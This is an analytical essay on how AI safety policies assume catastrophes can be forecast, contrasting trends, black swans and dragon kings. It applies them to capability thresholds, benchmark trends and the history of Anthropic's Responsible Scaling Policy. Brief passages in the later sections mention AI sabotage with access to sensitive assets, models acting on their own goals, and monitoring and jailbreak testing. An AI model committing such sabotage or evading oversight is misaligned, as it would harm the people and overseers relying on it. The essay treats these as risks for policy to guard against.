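# Trends, black swans and dragon kings: what AI safety policies assume about the predictability of catastrophe

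## Trends, black swans and dragon kings: three accounts of extreme events

AI safety policy consists of the laws, company commitments and proposals that aim to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. The gravest harm it addresses is a catastrophe of a kind that has not yet happened, so policy writers have to guess how one would come about. Some policies require developers to test each new model and add safeguards once it reaches a dangerous level of ability. That works if the tests reveal the danger before it does damage. Other policies would stop the training of stronger models, or prepare hospitals and power grids for disruption from any cause, and these can make sense even if tests give no warning. Each policy therefore contains a framing, an account of how a catastrophe would arise and so of how much warning there would be, though few policy documents state theirs openly.

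The most familiar framing is the trend. The black swan comes from the essayist and former trader Nassim Nicholas Taleb, and the dragon king from the physicist Didier Sornette. Both developed their ideas outside AI, while writing about markets, wars and earthquakes, which have long records to check the ideas against.

### Trends and what extrapolation assumes

A trend is a regular pattern of change in a measured quantity, such as a price that grows by about the same percentage every year. To extrapolate is to continue the pattern past the last measurement. A very simple model shows what this requires. Sornette and Osorio (2010), in *Prediction*, begin with a quantity whose value today is a fixed fraction $\beta$ of yesterday's value, plus random noise:

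$$r(t) = \beta\, r(t-1) + \epsilon(t)$$

Someone who knows $\beta$ can forecast tomorrow's value by multiplying today's by $\beta$, and no other forecast does better on average. This holds only until the regime changes, that is, until $\beta$ or the noise starts to behave differently. A longer record gives a more precise estimate of $\beta$ but cannot guarantee that $\beta$ will still hold tomorrow.

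Hong Kong's Hang Seng stock index grew by an average of 13.8% a year over thirty years, but Sornette (2009) points out in *Dragon-Kings, Black Swans and the Prediction of Crises* that it repeatedly accelerated and then crashed. Eight times, it peaked and then fell by more than 15% in under three weeks. An investor who extrapolated the average growth rate would have been roughly right about the thirty years as a whole but would have had no warning of any of the eight falls.

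In AI policy, the trend framing is the view that dangerous capabilities emerge along a measured curve that forecasters can extrapolate. This extrapolation works only if the process is stable, as it had to be for the Hang Seng investor, and the measurement tracks the danger itself. A test score can rise smoothly while the harm it is supposed to indicate stays at zero and then jumps.

### Black swans

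In the prologue to *The Black Swan*, Taleb (2007) defines a black swan as an event that meets three conditions. It lies outside regular expectations, because nothing in the past convincingly points to its possibility. Its impact is extreme. After it happens, people construct explanations that make it look predictable. Taleb's examples include the outbreak of war in 1914, the end of the Soviet bloc and the stock-market crash of 1987.

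The first condition depends on the observer. Taleb writes in a footnote that a black swan is "not an objective phenomenon". The attacks of 11 September 2001 were a black swan for the victims but not for the perpetrators, who had planned them. Calling an event a black swan is therefore a claim about what a particular observer knew, and it can be true of a regulator but false of an engineer at the company it regulates. The third condition makes such claims hard to check, because after a disaster somebody usually finds a memo in which someone predicted it, and the prediction then looks far more convincing than it did when it was written.

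Surprise can also be part of the cause. Taleb argues that if officials had thought the attack plausible on 10 September, they would have put locked bulletproof doors in the cockpits and it would not have taken place. He advises people to stop trying to predict black swans and to seek robustness to their own errors, though he expects those who do so to get little thanks. In his thought experiment, a legislator makes the airlines install the doors just in time to prevent the attack, but the airlines resent the expense and voters may well vote the legislator out. Taleb also warns against learning too exact a lesson from the last disaster, as the French did when they built the Maginot Line along the route of the previous German invasion and Hitler went around it.

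### Power laws

Many scientists hold, for a different reason, that the largest events give no warning. Their reasoning starts from the power law, a statistical pattern in which the share of events larger than some size $x$ falls in proportion to $x^{-\mu}$. The exponent $\mu$ sets how quickly large events become rare. If $\mu = 1$, then out of 10,000 events of size 1 or more, about 1,000 reach size 10, about 100 reach size 100, about ten reach size 1,000, and about one reaches size 10,000. Human height isn't distributed this way, since nobody is ten times as tall as the average. Sornette gives an exponent of about 2/3 for the size of earthquakes in a region such as California, measured by a rough proxy for energy. An earthquake ten times as large by that measure is then less than five times as rare.

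In the example, one in ten of the events that reach size 10 goes on to reach 100, and one in ten of those that reach 1,000 goes on to reach 10,000. The odds of another tenfold increase never change, so an event's current size does not indicate whether it is about to stop. The power law describes only final sizes, so it does not by itself show that giant events have no precursors. That conclusion also requires the premise that one mechanism produces small and giant events alike, which the physicist Per Bak made central to the theory of self-organised criticality. On this view, a great earthquake is a small earthquake that happened to keep going, and at its start it looks like all the small ones.

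Sornette treats this as the black swan view, as does much of the later literature, but it differs from Taleb's definition. Someone who has fitted a power law knows roughly how often giant events occur, even without knowing when the next one will come. *Quantifying the Unexpected* (2022) explores the difference with a simulation that draws 100 numbers from an unchanging power law with an upper limit, then draws 100,000 more and measures how far each new record departs from what the earlier numbers implied. In 1,000 repetitions, no record fell in the region that the paper reserves for black swans, whereas all four black swans it had identified did. The paper attributes black swans to abrupt shifts in the upper limit.

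### Dragon kings

Sornette rejects the premise that a single mechanism produces events of all sizes. A dragon king is an extreme event that is larger than the power law for smaller events predicts, because it was produced by an amplifying mechanism that is inactive most of the time. "King" refers to royal fortunes, which can far exceed what the distribution of everyone else's wealth would allow, and "dragon" to an animal of a different kind. For example, the sizes of French cities closely follow a power law except for Paris, which is several times larger than the law predicts. Sornette attributes the excess to centuries of centralised government.

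The clearest case comes from laboratory tests in which researchers put a sample of rock or composite material under a steady load and record the tiny bursts of sound as microcracks form. The energies of these bursts follow a power law until the sample breaks. In *Haicheng and Tangshan Earthquakes as Potential Dragon-Kings*, Li and Sornette (2025) report that the final burst is many orders of magnitude larger than any before it. The amplifier is positive feedback, a process whose results strengthen their own cause. Each crack shifts load onto the material still intact, which then cracks sooner. Close to the end, activity grows roughly as $1/(t_c - t)^m$, where $t_c$ is the moment of failure. If $m = 1$, activity increases tenfold between a hundred hours and ten hours before the break, and tenfold again by one hour before. Since the whole curve depends on $t_c$, an engineer can estimate $t_c$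 from the earlier part. According to Sornette, the European aerospace industry routinely uses a refined version of this method to check composite structures.

A financial bubble has the same structure, with buyers in place of cracks. Rising prices attract people who expect further rises, and their purchases push prices up more. The growth rate itself increases, so the price climbs faster than exponentially, which cannot last. Sornette compares the market at this stage to a ruler balanced upright on a fingertip, which any slight disturbance will topple. In his account, the underlying cause of the crash is this instability rather than the particular disturbance that triggers it.

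The crash that may follow shows up in the statistics of drawdowns, which are cumulative losses from a peak to the next trough. The Nasdaq index falls 10% in a day about once in four years, or on one trading day in 1,000. If days were independent, three such falls in a row would have a probability of one in a billion and occur about once in four million years. Markets around the world have had many crashes of that size within decades, so the days cannot be independent, and losses during a crash set off more losses.

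A system may produce dragon kings only under certain conditions. Sornette associates them with phase transitions, in which a gradual change in some condition abruptly reorganises the whole system, as when cooling water freezes. The neurologist Ivan Osorio and colleagues, whose experiment Sornette describes, produced such a change in rats with a drug that strengthens the influence of neurons on one another. In nine rats on a fairly low dose, the energies of epileptic seizures followed a power law. In nineteen rats on the highest dose they could survive, there were more very large seizures than a power law would predict. This gives forecasters a reason to watch how strongly the parts of a system act on each other. Sornette (2026) draws the same conclusion about political crises in *Toward a Geopolitical Crisis Observatory*, where the aim is to detect changes in the underlying mechanism that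 extrapolating past trends will not reveal.

For some systems, theory predicts the signs of an approaching transition. Sornette and Ouillon (2012), in *Dragon-kings*, list slower recovery from small disturbances, larger internal fluctuations and closer coordination between distant parts. They also allow for dragon kings that give no such signs. If the size of the system alone controls the event, it may occur at random times, and forecasters can then know only its average frequency. The definition therefore supports calling dragon kings only "possibly detectable in advance".

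### How good the evidence is

Outside the laboratory, the case for dragon kings is much weaker. Whether an event is an outlier depends on the curve it was expected to follow, and Janczura and Weron (2011), in *Black swans or dragon kings?*, concluded that dragon kings are "a model dependent feature". Earlier work by Anders Johansen and Sornette had found that about 99% of Nasdaq drawdowns fit one distribution and a handful of crashes did not. Janczura and Weron fitted the same type of curve to 1,543 drawdowns from 1971 to 2000, and almost all of the largest tenth deviated from it. When they fitted the curve to the upper tail alone, even the worst crashes fell within the expected range.

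Sornette and Ouillon replied that the test had in fact confirmed two regimes, since the largest tenth of drawdowns follows a different distribution from the rest, and that the second regime reflects a different mechanism. Their reply does show that this type of curve cannot describe all drawdowns at once. But a single distribution with a heavier tail might fit the whole set, as Janczura and Weron suspect, so the reply does not establish that feedback produced the largest drawdowns.

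Chance can also produce values that look like dragon kings. In a sample from a power law, the largest value is sometimes ten or more times the second largest. With the exponent of 1 from the example above, this happens in one sample out of ten, and we usually have only one historical sample. Liu, Dashti Moghaddam and Serota (2023), in *Are there Dragon Kings in the Stock Market?*, studied five decades of volatility in the S&P 500 index and found values that rose above the power law, as dragon kings do, but fell below it at the very end of the tail.

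The hypothesis remains unconfirmed for great earthquakes. Sornette and Ouillon saw "no irrefutable evidence" for it in 2012. They also wrote that a closely related idea, that each fault has its own characteristic large earthquake, had failed whenever seismologists tested it on later events. That idea had nonetheless shaped the hazard calculations for the Tohoku region of Japan, where experts thought a magnitude 9.0 earthquake essentially impossible until one struck in March 2011. Li and Sornette have since reported a signal in two Chinese earthquakes, at Haicheng in 1975 and Tangshan in 1976. From the seismic record before each main shock, they estimated the probability that the ordinary pattern would produce such an outlier at 1% or less for Haicheng and 2 to 5% for Tangshan. They urge caution because there were few earlier shocks to compare with. *New horizon in the statistical physics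 of earthquakes* (2024) notes that the outliers one finds depend largely on the area and period one chooses.

The record of bubble forecasts is mixed. Jiang, Zhou, Sornette and colleagues (2009), in *Bubble Diagnosis and Prediction of the 2005-2007 and 2008-2009 Chinese stock market bubbles*, claim two successful forecasts in China and earlier ones of the peaks of British house prices in 2004, American house prices in 2006 and oil in July 2008. Johansen and Sornette (2000), in *The Nasdaq crash of April 2000*, admit to two false alarms. In October 1997 the market fell by only 7% and recovered, and in October 1999 it also recovered without a crash. They call both outcomes consistent with the theory, which predicts the end of a bubble but allows that end to be gentle. This makes the theory hard to refute with any single failure. *Testing for financial crashes using the Log Periodic Power Law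 mode* (2010) objects that the method fits seven parameters to very noisy data, and reports that only one of two predictions published before the expected date came true.

Judging whether Sornette's forecasting method works requires a full count of the forecasts made in advance, including false alarms, and not just a list of successes. Sornette founded the Financial Crisis Observatory in 2008 partly to test the method systematically. Sornette (2025), in *Mastering Uncertainty*, cites the 2006 housing peak and the Chinese corrections as validation, but these examples don't show how many other warnings were false alarms.

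### One event, several descriptions

The same event can fit more than one of these descriptions, because a trend is a fact about past measurements, a black swan is defined by what a given observer knew, and a dragon king is defined by what generated it. A lender in 2006 who assumed that American house prices would go on rising was extrapolating a trend, and the collapse was a black swan to that lender. On Sornette's account it was also a dragon king, because buying and easy credit had been reinforcing each other for years. The attacks of 11 September are Taleb's standard example of a black swan, but they were not a dragon king when measured by market loss. Janczura and Weron ranked American catastrophes from 1990 to 2004 by that measure, and the attacks lay within the range that a power law predicts, as did Hurricane Andrew and the Northridge earthquake.

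Warning time, the time between a usable sign of danger and the harm, is the main difference for anyone who has to prepare. The two Chinese earthquakes show why the sign has to be usable. A dense swarm of foreshocks preceded the Haicheng earthquake, the authorities issued a forecast, and people left their homes in freezing weather before it struck. Seventeen months later the Tangshan earthquake came without an official warning and killed nearly 240,000 people. Both earthquakes pass Li and Sornette's test for a dragon king, but that test came half a century later, too late to warn anyone in Tangshan. Li and Sornette think that more systematic procedures might have detected the signs of the Tangshan earthquake in time.

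If danger follows a trend, warning can begin years ahead and planners can schedule their safeguards, provided the trend continues. If it comes from an amplifying feedback, warning begins when someone can measure the feedback, and the remaining time shrinks as the process speeds up. Sornette argues that a system can amplify a shock enormously while the usual indicators of stability look normal, which could shorten the warning further. The victims of a black swan get no warning, so only protection already in place, like the locked cockpit door, can help them. A company that needs six months to install a safeguard can act on a sign that comes a year ahead, but if the sign comes only six weeks ahead, the safeguard helps only if the company began installing it before the sign appeared.

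## Capability thresholds and the forecast they rely on

Many AI developers have promised to take certain steps if a test shows that a model has become dangerous. Holden Karnofsky explained the reasoning in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. Karnofsky describes an if-then commitment as a promise that if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and that the developer will delay the model if they aren't. Karnofsky had helped develop the idea in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and the first companies published such policies late that year.

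### Karnofsky's example

The primer's example is a model that could guide a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction. Some chemical and biological weapons are fairly cheap to make with the right training, but few people have that training, and very few of them would want to use it this way. A model that could stand in for an expert adviser would put such weapons within reach of many more people.

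Karnofsky starts by defining a "tripwire", which most companies call a capability threshold. Here it is the ability to coach a malicious person through producing and releasing the weapon, with a substantial chance of success. In the notes, this person has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep experience in the field, and a substantial chance might mean more than 10%. A company whose model has this ability may release it only in a form that reliably prevents a determined user from getting the advice. It must also guard the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, well enough that a terrorist group would be very unlikely to obtain them. Training the model to refuse would not be enough, because anyone who has the weights can undo that training.

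In an ideal evaluation, researchers would give novices a laboratory and the model, ask them to build the weapon, and compare their results with those of a group without the model. Nobody can run that trial safely, but researchers can set volunteers a similarly difficult task with a harmless microbe, or simply ask the model questions about biology. Most tests in use when Karnofsky wrote were of the second kind, which is much easier than the real task. A model that fails them is probably far from the threshold, but one that passes may or may not be close.

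Karnofsky's remedy is to add a buffer by requiring safeguards when tests suggest that the ability is near, rather than when the model clearly has it. If the safeguards aren't ready by then, the company withholds the model and probably stops developing stronger ones until the safeguards are ready.

Twelve companies had published safety policies for frontier models by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine of the policies contained capability thresholds, and eight set conditions for halting development. The policies most often covered the threats of biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. In November 2026 Anthropic, which had revised its policy in July, stated in a stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for AI-driven acceleration. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI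 research right now*, argues that Anthropic has already met it.

### Agreement without a date

Karnofsky presents if-then commitments as a compromise between people who expect dangerous abilities soon and people who expect them late or never. If the first group is right, companies adopt the safeguards soon, and if the sceptics are right, companies do little more than run the tests. Painter (2025) draws on experience as METR's policy director to make the same case in *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*. Arguments about the speed of AI progress tend to end in a clash of intuitions, but a company can decide how it would respond to a specific threat without settling those arguments.

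This is right about dates, since the same promise works for someone who expects the weapon-advising model in 2027 and someone who expects it in 2045. But someone who expects the ability to appear all at once, in a single training run, has a reason to object, because no test result would fall inside the buffer and it would be useless. The commitment therefore depends on gradual and measurable growth, which places it within the trend framing. That label is an inference from how the mechanism works. Karnofsky does not use it, and he warns that capabilities could change quickly and unpredictably.

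Delaying release can make up for a missed warning when the danger comes from the model's users. Even if the ability arrives suddenly, the company can test the finished model and withhold it until the safeguards are ready. Delay doesn't help when the danger begins as soon as the weights exist, either because someone may steal them or because the model may itself act harmfully inside the company. Karnofsky's example includes theft, which is why a company without adequate security shouldn't even store such a model. The delay also depends on the company's resolve. Karnofsky accepts that early voluntary commitments may contain an escape clause, which frees a company from its promise if a rival that made no such promise is close to building more capable models.

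The company also has to know what to test for. In a passage quoted by METR, Google DeepMind says it sets its thresholds by analysing the "main foreseeable paths" to severe harm. A model could cause harm by another path without crossing any of these thresholds, and that harm would be a black swan to the company. Karnofsky concedes in the Carnegie Endowment primer that risks nobody has thought of may turn out to matter more than the ones now under study. Safeguards that help against many threats, such as strong security for model weights, partly address this problem because they would also help against some threats the company didn't foresee. To that extent the policy, like resilience, works without a forecast.

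Disagreement about dates also affects how much a company spends. Karnofsky expects developers to plan backwards from their own predictions, so if they think an ability is N years away, their security team must be ready in N years. Two directors who sign the same promise but expect a different N will fund very different teams. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) also makes timing one of five criteria for choosing a threshold, since the ability should be one that might emerge relatively soon. People who disagree about which abilities are coming soon may therefore disagree about which thresholds to have.

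### The timing condition

Growth has to be gradual relative to the time a company needs to react. Let $D$ be the distance between today's best model and the threshold, $r$ the rate of progress, $I$ the interval between evaluations and $B$ the time it takes to build the safeguards. Suppose that today's test gives no cause to act and the company begins building only after the next one. It will then finish after a time $I + B$, and the safeguards will be ready before a model crosses the threshold if

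$$\frac{D}{r} \ge I + B$$

To see how sensitive this is, consider the *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which the research group Epoch AI uses to combine many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single scale. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026. In September, Epoch AI had estimated that the best score was rising by about 14 points a year, or 1.17 points a month. Suppose a company has a threshold at 180 on this index, tests once a month and needs three months to build its safeguards.

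At the trend rate, models gain the remaining six points in 5.1 months. The company needs four months, so it has about a month to spare. If progress is twice as fast, the six points take 2.6 months, and the company will finish too late even if it starts building today and tests every day instead of every month.

The same condition implies that work on the safeguards has to begin $r(I + B)$ points below the threshold. This buffer grows in proportion to the rate $r$.

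| Rate of progress (points a year) | Months until 180 | Buffer needed (points) | Score at which work must begin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 5.1 | 4.7 | 175.3 |
| 18 | 4.0 | 6.0 | 174.0 |
| 28 | 2.6 | 9.3 | 170.7 |

An increase from 14 to 18 points a year, less than 30%, uses up the whole margin. A company that set its buffer by the old trend would start at a score of 175.3, but at the doubled rate it should start at 170.7.

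The formula treats progress as continuous, but models arrive one at a time. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) gives Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164, ten points below Fable 5.2. That step is larger than the six points in the example. Some of the gap could come from re-estimation, since *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a change in how Epoch AI calculates the index. A developer can make the steps smaller by testing partly trained versions of a model, and several company policies provide for evaluations during training.

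### How smooth progress has been

The case for reliable trends starts with scaling laws, which relate the computing power behind a model to its general ability. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, cites more than a decade of evidence for them in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. METR tracks a more concrete measure called the time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes about half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. In its original analysis, METR found that the longest time horizon of any model doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

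Progress in 2025 gave some support to the expectation that capabilities would improve smoothly. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had seen reasonable arguments that much larger training runs would push the time horizon to eight hours by August. Progress sped up somewhat, but without very large jumps.

The rate has been less steady. In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated the time horizons with a larger set of tasks. It found a doubling time of 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023, and 89 days since 2024. A company that had planned on the 196-day figure would have had less than half the time it expected between doublings since 2024. The estimates depend partly on the choice of tasks, as the older set gives 165 days instead of 131 for the period since 2023.

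Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tests this more formally by fitting eight kinds of curve to the early part of each record and checking how well each one predicts the later part. On three of four measures, the best predictions came from a pair of straight lines, one for older models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The second line starts higher and rises two to three times as fast. A forecaster in early 2024 would have extended the first line and got both the level and the slope wrong, for the same reason that Sornette and Osorio's simple forecast fails when the regime changes.

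One of the other seven candidates was a hyperbola, which rises towards infinity at a fixed date, much as the cracking does in Sornette's rock samples before they break. Several accelerating curves predicted individual measures nearly as well as the pair of lines. The data therefore don't show whether AI progress changed pace once or is still accelerating. The difference matters to a planner because, if progress is still accelerating, $r$ is already out of date when the company measures it. The fourth measure, from a set of machine-learning problems that allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

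Since then the evidence has moved further from a steady trend. Bogaart and colleagues note that Fable 5.2's score of 174 was higher than the earlier trend for reasoning models would have predicted. The doubled rate in the table is also close to an estimate of actual progress. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing at about twice their earlier rate, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times.

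In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20, but Cotra raised the figure in case the recent, faster pace continued. Within two months METR had measured Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, up from about five for the previous leader, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) judged the prediction much too conservative.

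The measurement that overturned the forecast was very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Understanding AI quotes David Rein of METR calling it "extremely noisy". Opus 4.6 had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so few remained that could be used to measure the limit of its ability. METR had also timed human experts on only five of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the times for the rest.

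That interval covers 3.6 doublings, which is more than ten months of progress even at one doubling every 89 days. A company with a threshold inside the interval could not tell whether it had most of a year left or had already crossed it. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* advises policymakers to watch the slope of the curve more than the current point on it. This is reasonable for planning several years ahead, but the timing condition also needs the current point, because $D$ cannot be calculated without it.

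### Whether the curves track the danger

A regular trend can still measure the wrong quantity. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that multiplying task length by the same factor does not always make tasks harder for AI by the same amount. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart. A steady doubling time may therefore hide changes in how fast ability is growing.

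A general index can also point a regulator concerned with automated programming to the wrong model. When OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the Epoch index with 166, Lee found that Fable 5.1 was still ahead on software engineering, by 167 to 164.

Models have also done better on benchmarks than in ordinary work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do. None of them, including the two that rank highest on Epoch AI's index, met its standard for an employee. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolated time horizons with data from inside two companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as the tasks that models completed at OpenAI and 41 times as long as those at Google. Naam's data include little from Anthropic, which has published less data of this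 kind.

In November 2026 METR extended its tests to cover longer and more open-ended work. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities relevant to AI research are growing fast and becoming harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two tasks that called for judgment. Models designed new evaluations for METR, none of which its staff considered useful, and graded philosophical arguments less well than people did.

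If benchmarks overstate what models can do in practice, a threshold based on them takes effect too early. That wastes money and delays useful products, but it is safer than a threshold that takes effect too late. A threshold could be too late if a dangerous ability depends on judgment. Developers made rapid gains in coding and mathematics partly because a computer can check the answers, which suits reinforcement learning, a method that trains a model by rewarding success. If they found a comparable way to train judgment, abilities that had lagged behind the trend could catch up quickly, and nobody could predict when from the old measurements.

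### When models pass the hardest tests

Companies have usually justified releasing a model by showing that it lacks a dangerous ability. Painter expected this to become harder for almost every threat. METR had spent months writing research tasks that would take a human expert eight hours, but found that models did about as well on them as people do in the first two hours. Painter suggested that companies might eventually have to base thresholds on other signs, such as how much their staff use a model or what incidents occur. Incident reports are easier to interpret than test scores, but they may come only after harm has occurred.

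Karnofsky proposed handling this problem with "limit evals", the hardest evaluations that a company could in principle run within a year or so. In one example, a model guides an amateur through the whole of a safe task that is as difficult as making the weapon. A model that succeeds may still lack the dangerous ability, but no practical test remains that could show this. The company should then assume a strong possibility that the model has crossed the threshold and apply the safeguards.

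This rule changes what the company does when measurement fails, because doubt now counts in favour of safeguards. But recruiting amateurs and supervising them in a laboratory is slow, and the wait for results adds to $I$. In the example with a threshold at 180, safeguards take three of the 5.1 months available, so a trial longer than about two months would finish too late.

### Thresholds in European and Californian law

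Lawmakers and regulators have taken up the same design. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI sets out how companies that sign it can meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. In the passage that METR reproduces, signatories agree to define measurable tiers for each major risk. The tiers must refer to what a model can do, and at least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached, so a company always has a next threshold to watch for.

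Signatories also agree to estimate when they will have a model beyond the highest tier their models have reached. They may give a range of dates or a probability distribution. Karnofsky's compromise was meant to let people cooperate without agreeing on a date, but each signatory to the Code agrees to supply one. In the timing condition, this estimate is $D/r$, and a regulator could compare it with the time the company will need to build its safeguards. A company that extrapolated from a period of slower progress would report a date that is too late.

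California's Senate Bill 53, a transparency law passed in 2025, applies to developers of models trained with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations. It places heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million, who must publish and follow a framework that includes the thresholds they use to judge whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. The developers choose these risk thresholds themselves.

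Computing power is a convenient trigger because a developer knows roughly how much it will use before training begins. The trigger does not depend on a successful evaluation, and it still works if ability jumps suddenly. But it assumes that the computing power used in training remains a fair guide to danger. Epoch AI's researchers link the arrival of reasoning models partly to the use of more computing power when models are run, which a training threshold does not count.

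Amodei explains that in 2023 and 2024 Anthropic expected serious risks from AI but did not know what form they would take or how best to test for them. Detailed rules might have missed the important risks, so the company first supported transparency laws such as SB 53, which would give legislators the evidence to write targeted laws. Amodei now considers the risks clear enough to require testing of models above a computing threshold and to let the government block a model that poses unacceptable dangers in any of four named areas. Stricter measures would follow if AI came to threaten humanity as a whole.

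This is an if-then plan for a legislature, and it depends on the same condition with a much larger $B$. Amodei observes that Congress can take several years to act and worries that early government measures are already at least a year behind the technology. At 14 points a year on the Epoch index, a legislature that needs two years to pass a law would have to start 28 points before the danger arrives. At the doubled rate, it would have to start 56 points before, when existing models would look far less capable than the ones the law is meant to control.

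## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, before any other company had such a framework, and had revised it eight times by July 2026. The policy's history is therefore the longest record of what happens to an if-then commitment when models approach a threshold.

### The 2023 design

Anthropic grouped its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Each level set rules for releasing a model and for protecting its weights, and a model that passed a capability threshold needed the safeguards of the next level. Anthropic (2026) explains that it defined levels 2 and 3 in detail but left level 4 and above largely undefined because it could not yet specify safeguards for models several generations away. It hoped to do so once it understood those models better.

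The original policy, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, also committed Anthropic to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them outran its ability to follow the safety procedures for their level. At first, the only exception was for an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI. In October 2024 Anthropic widened the exception, which now permitted it to lower its safeguards if another developer had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the danger and press the US government to regulate.

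This design relied on a forecast about politics. Anthropic knew that some later safeguards, such as protecting a model from the intelligence service of a major state, might be more than any single company could provide. It hoped that by the time they were needed, the world would see the danger clearly and governments would help.

The policy also relied on a forecast about capabilities. The first version set the buffer below a threshold at a sixfold increase in scale. In its log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) admits that its evaluations in one domain never aimed to establish this buffer, and that its techniques could not predict one with confidence. It used rough predictions instead, and judged the risk minimal because capabilities were improving smoothly with scale. By the time the 2024 version dropped the fixed buffer, Anthropic was relying on this smooth trend to make up for weak measurements.

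### Level 3 safeguards in May 2025

The biological threshold came first. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) defines it as the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, obtain and use weapons of mass destruction. The policy measures this help against what the same people could do with funding, up to a year, and the online resources of 2023.

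Anthropic had to treat a model as having crossed the threshold unless it could show that the model was far enough below it, as under Karnofsky's rule for limit evals. It applied this rule in May 2025 and activated level 3 for the relevant models. Programs called classifiers now screened users' requests and the model's answers to block dangerous biological content. Tighter security protected the weights against criminals, terrorists and most other attackers short of a state that targeted the company specifically.

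Anthropic did not pause, because the safeguards were ready, and it later described their cost as reasonable. The if-then design worked roughly as Karnofsky intended. However, Anthropic made the standard easier to meet in the same month by excluding, from 14 May, sophisticated insiders, meaning staff who have or can request access to the systems that process model weights. It argued that the threats in question did not warrant protection against such insiders. Mowshowitz complains more generally that the company changed requirements when they became inconvenient.

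### The zone of ambiguity

Nine months later Anthropic still did not know whether its models had crossed the biological threshold. The models passed most of the tests Anthropic could run quickly, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. But this did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic calls this the "zone of ambiguity". It had supported a long laboratory trial to resolve the question, but the results were also ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models exist by the time they finish.

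Hong and colleagues published evidence of this kind in February 2026, in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from AI models made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of biology tasks.

This is reassuring about the models in the trial, but a result without statistical significance doesn't rule out an effect that matters. If four of 76 people succeeded without a model and eight of 76 succeeded with one, the success rate would have doubled to just over 10%, the figure Karnofsky suggested for a substantial chance, yet a gap of four people could easily arise by luck. The trial also tested models from the middle of 2025. Epoch AI estimated that the best models gain 14 points a year on its index, and at that rate they would have gained about nine points by the time the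 trial was published.

Anthropic had a similar difficulty with its threshold for automated research, which was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this threshold, but said that ruling it out was becoming harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like. Two weeks later it replaced the whole policy and dropped the threshold. Williams and Freund point out that it also dropped the duty to present a full case that it had reduced the resulting risks to an acceptable level.

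### What replaced the old commitments

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February. It separates what the company plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from its recommendations for all frontier developers. Most of the recommendations are for developers to present a "strong argument" that a given catastrophe will not become significantly more likely.

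| Ability of the AI system | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the whole industry |
|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic training to make known types of chemical or biological weapon | Keep protections at least as strong as level 3 | A strong argument covering individuals and small teams |
| Helping expert teams to make novel weapons of this kind | Extend level 3 protections to more uses and advise governments on the likeliest threats | A strong argument covering well-resourced groups, probably with security against theft by states |
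| Sabotage by a system with access to sensitive assets | Publish what is known about its abilities, behaviour and monitoring | A strong argument that it will not commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe likelier |
| Automating or greatly accelerating research | Ambitious security projects, AI-checked logs of all critical development work and systematic tests of the models' behaviour | A strong argument covering state-backed users, malicious insiders and the system's own goals |

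Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the recommendations unilaterally. It added two kinds of publication to make its conduct easier to check. One, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, lists nonbinding public goals, and the company grades its own progress on them. One goal was to find jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards) at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. The target date was 1 January 2027, and Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records the goal as completed on 6 October 2026.

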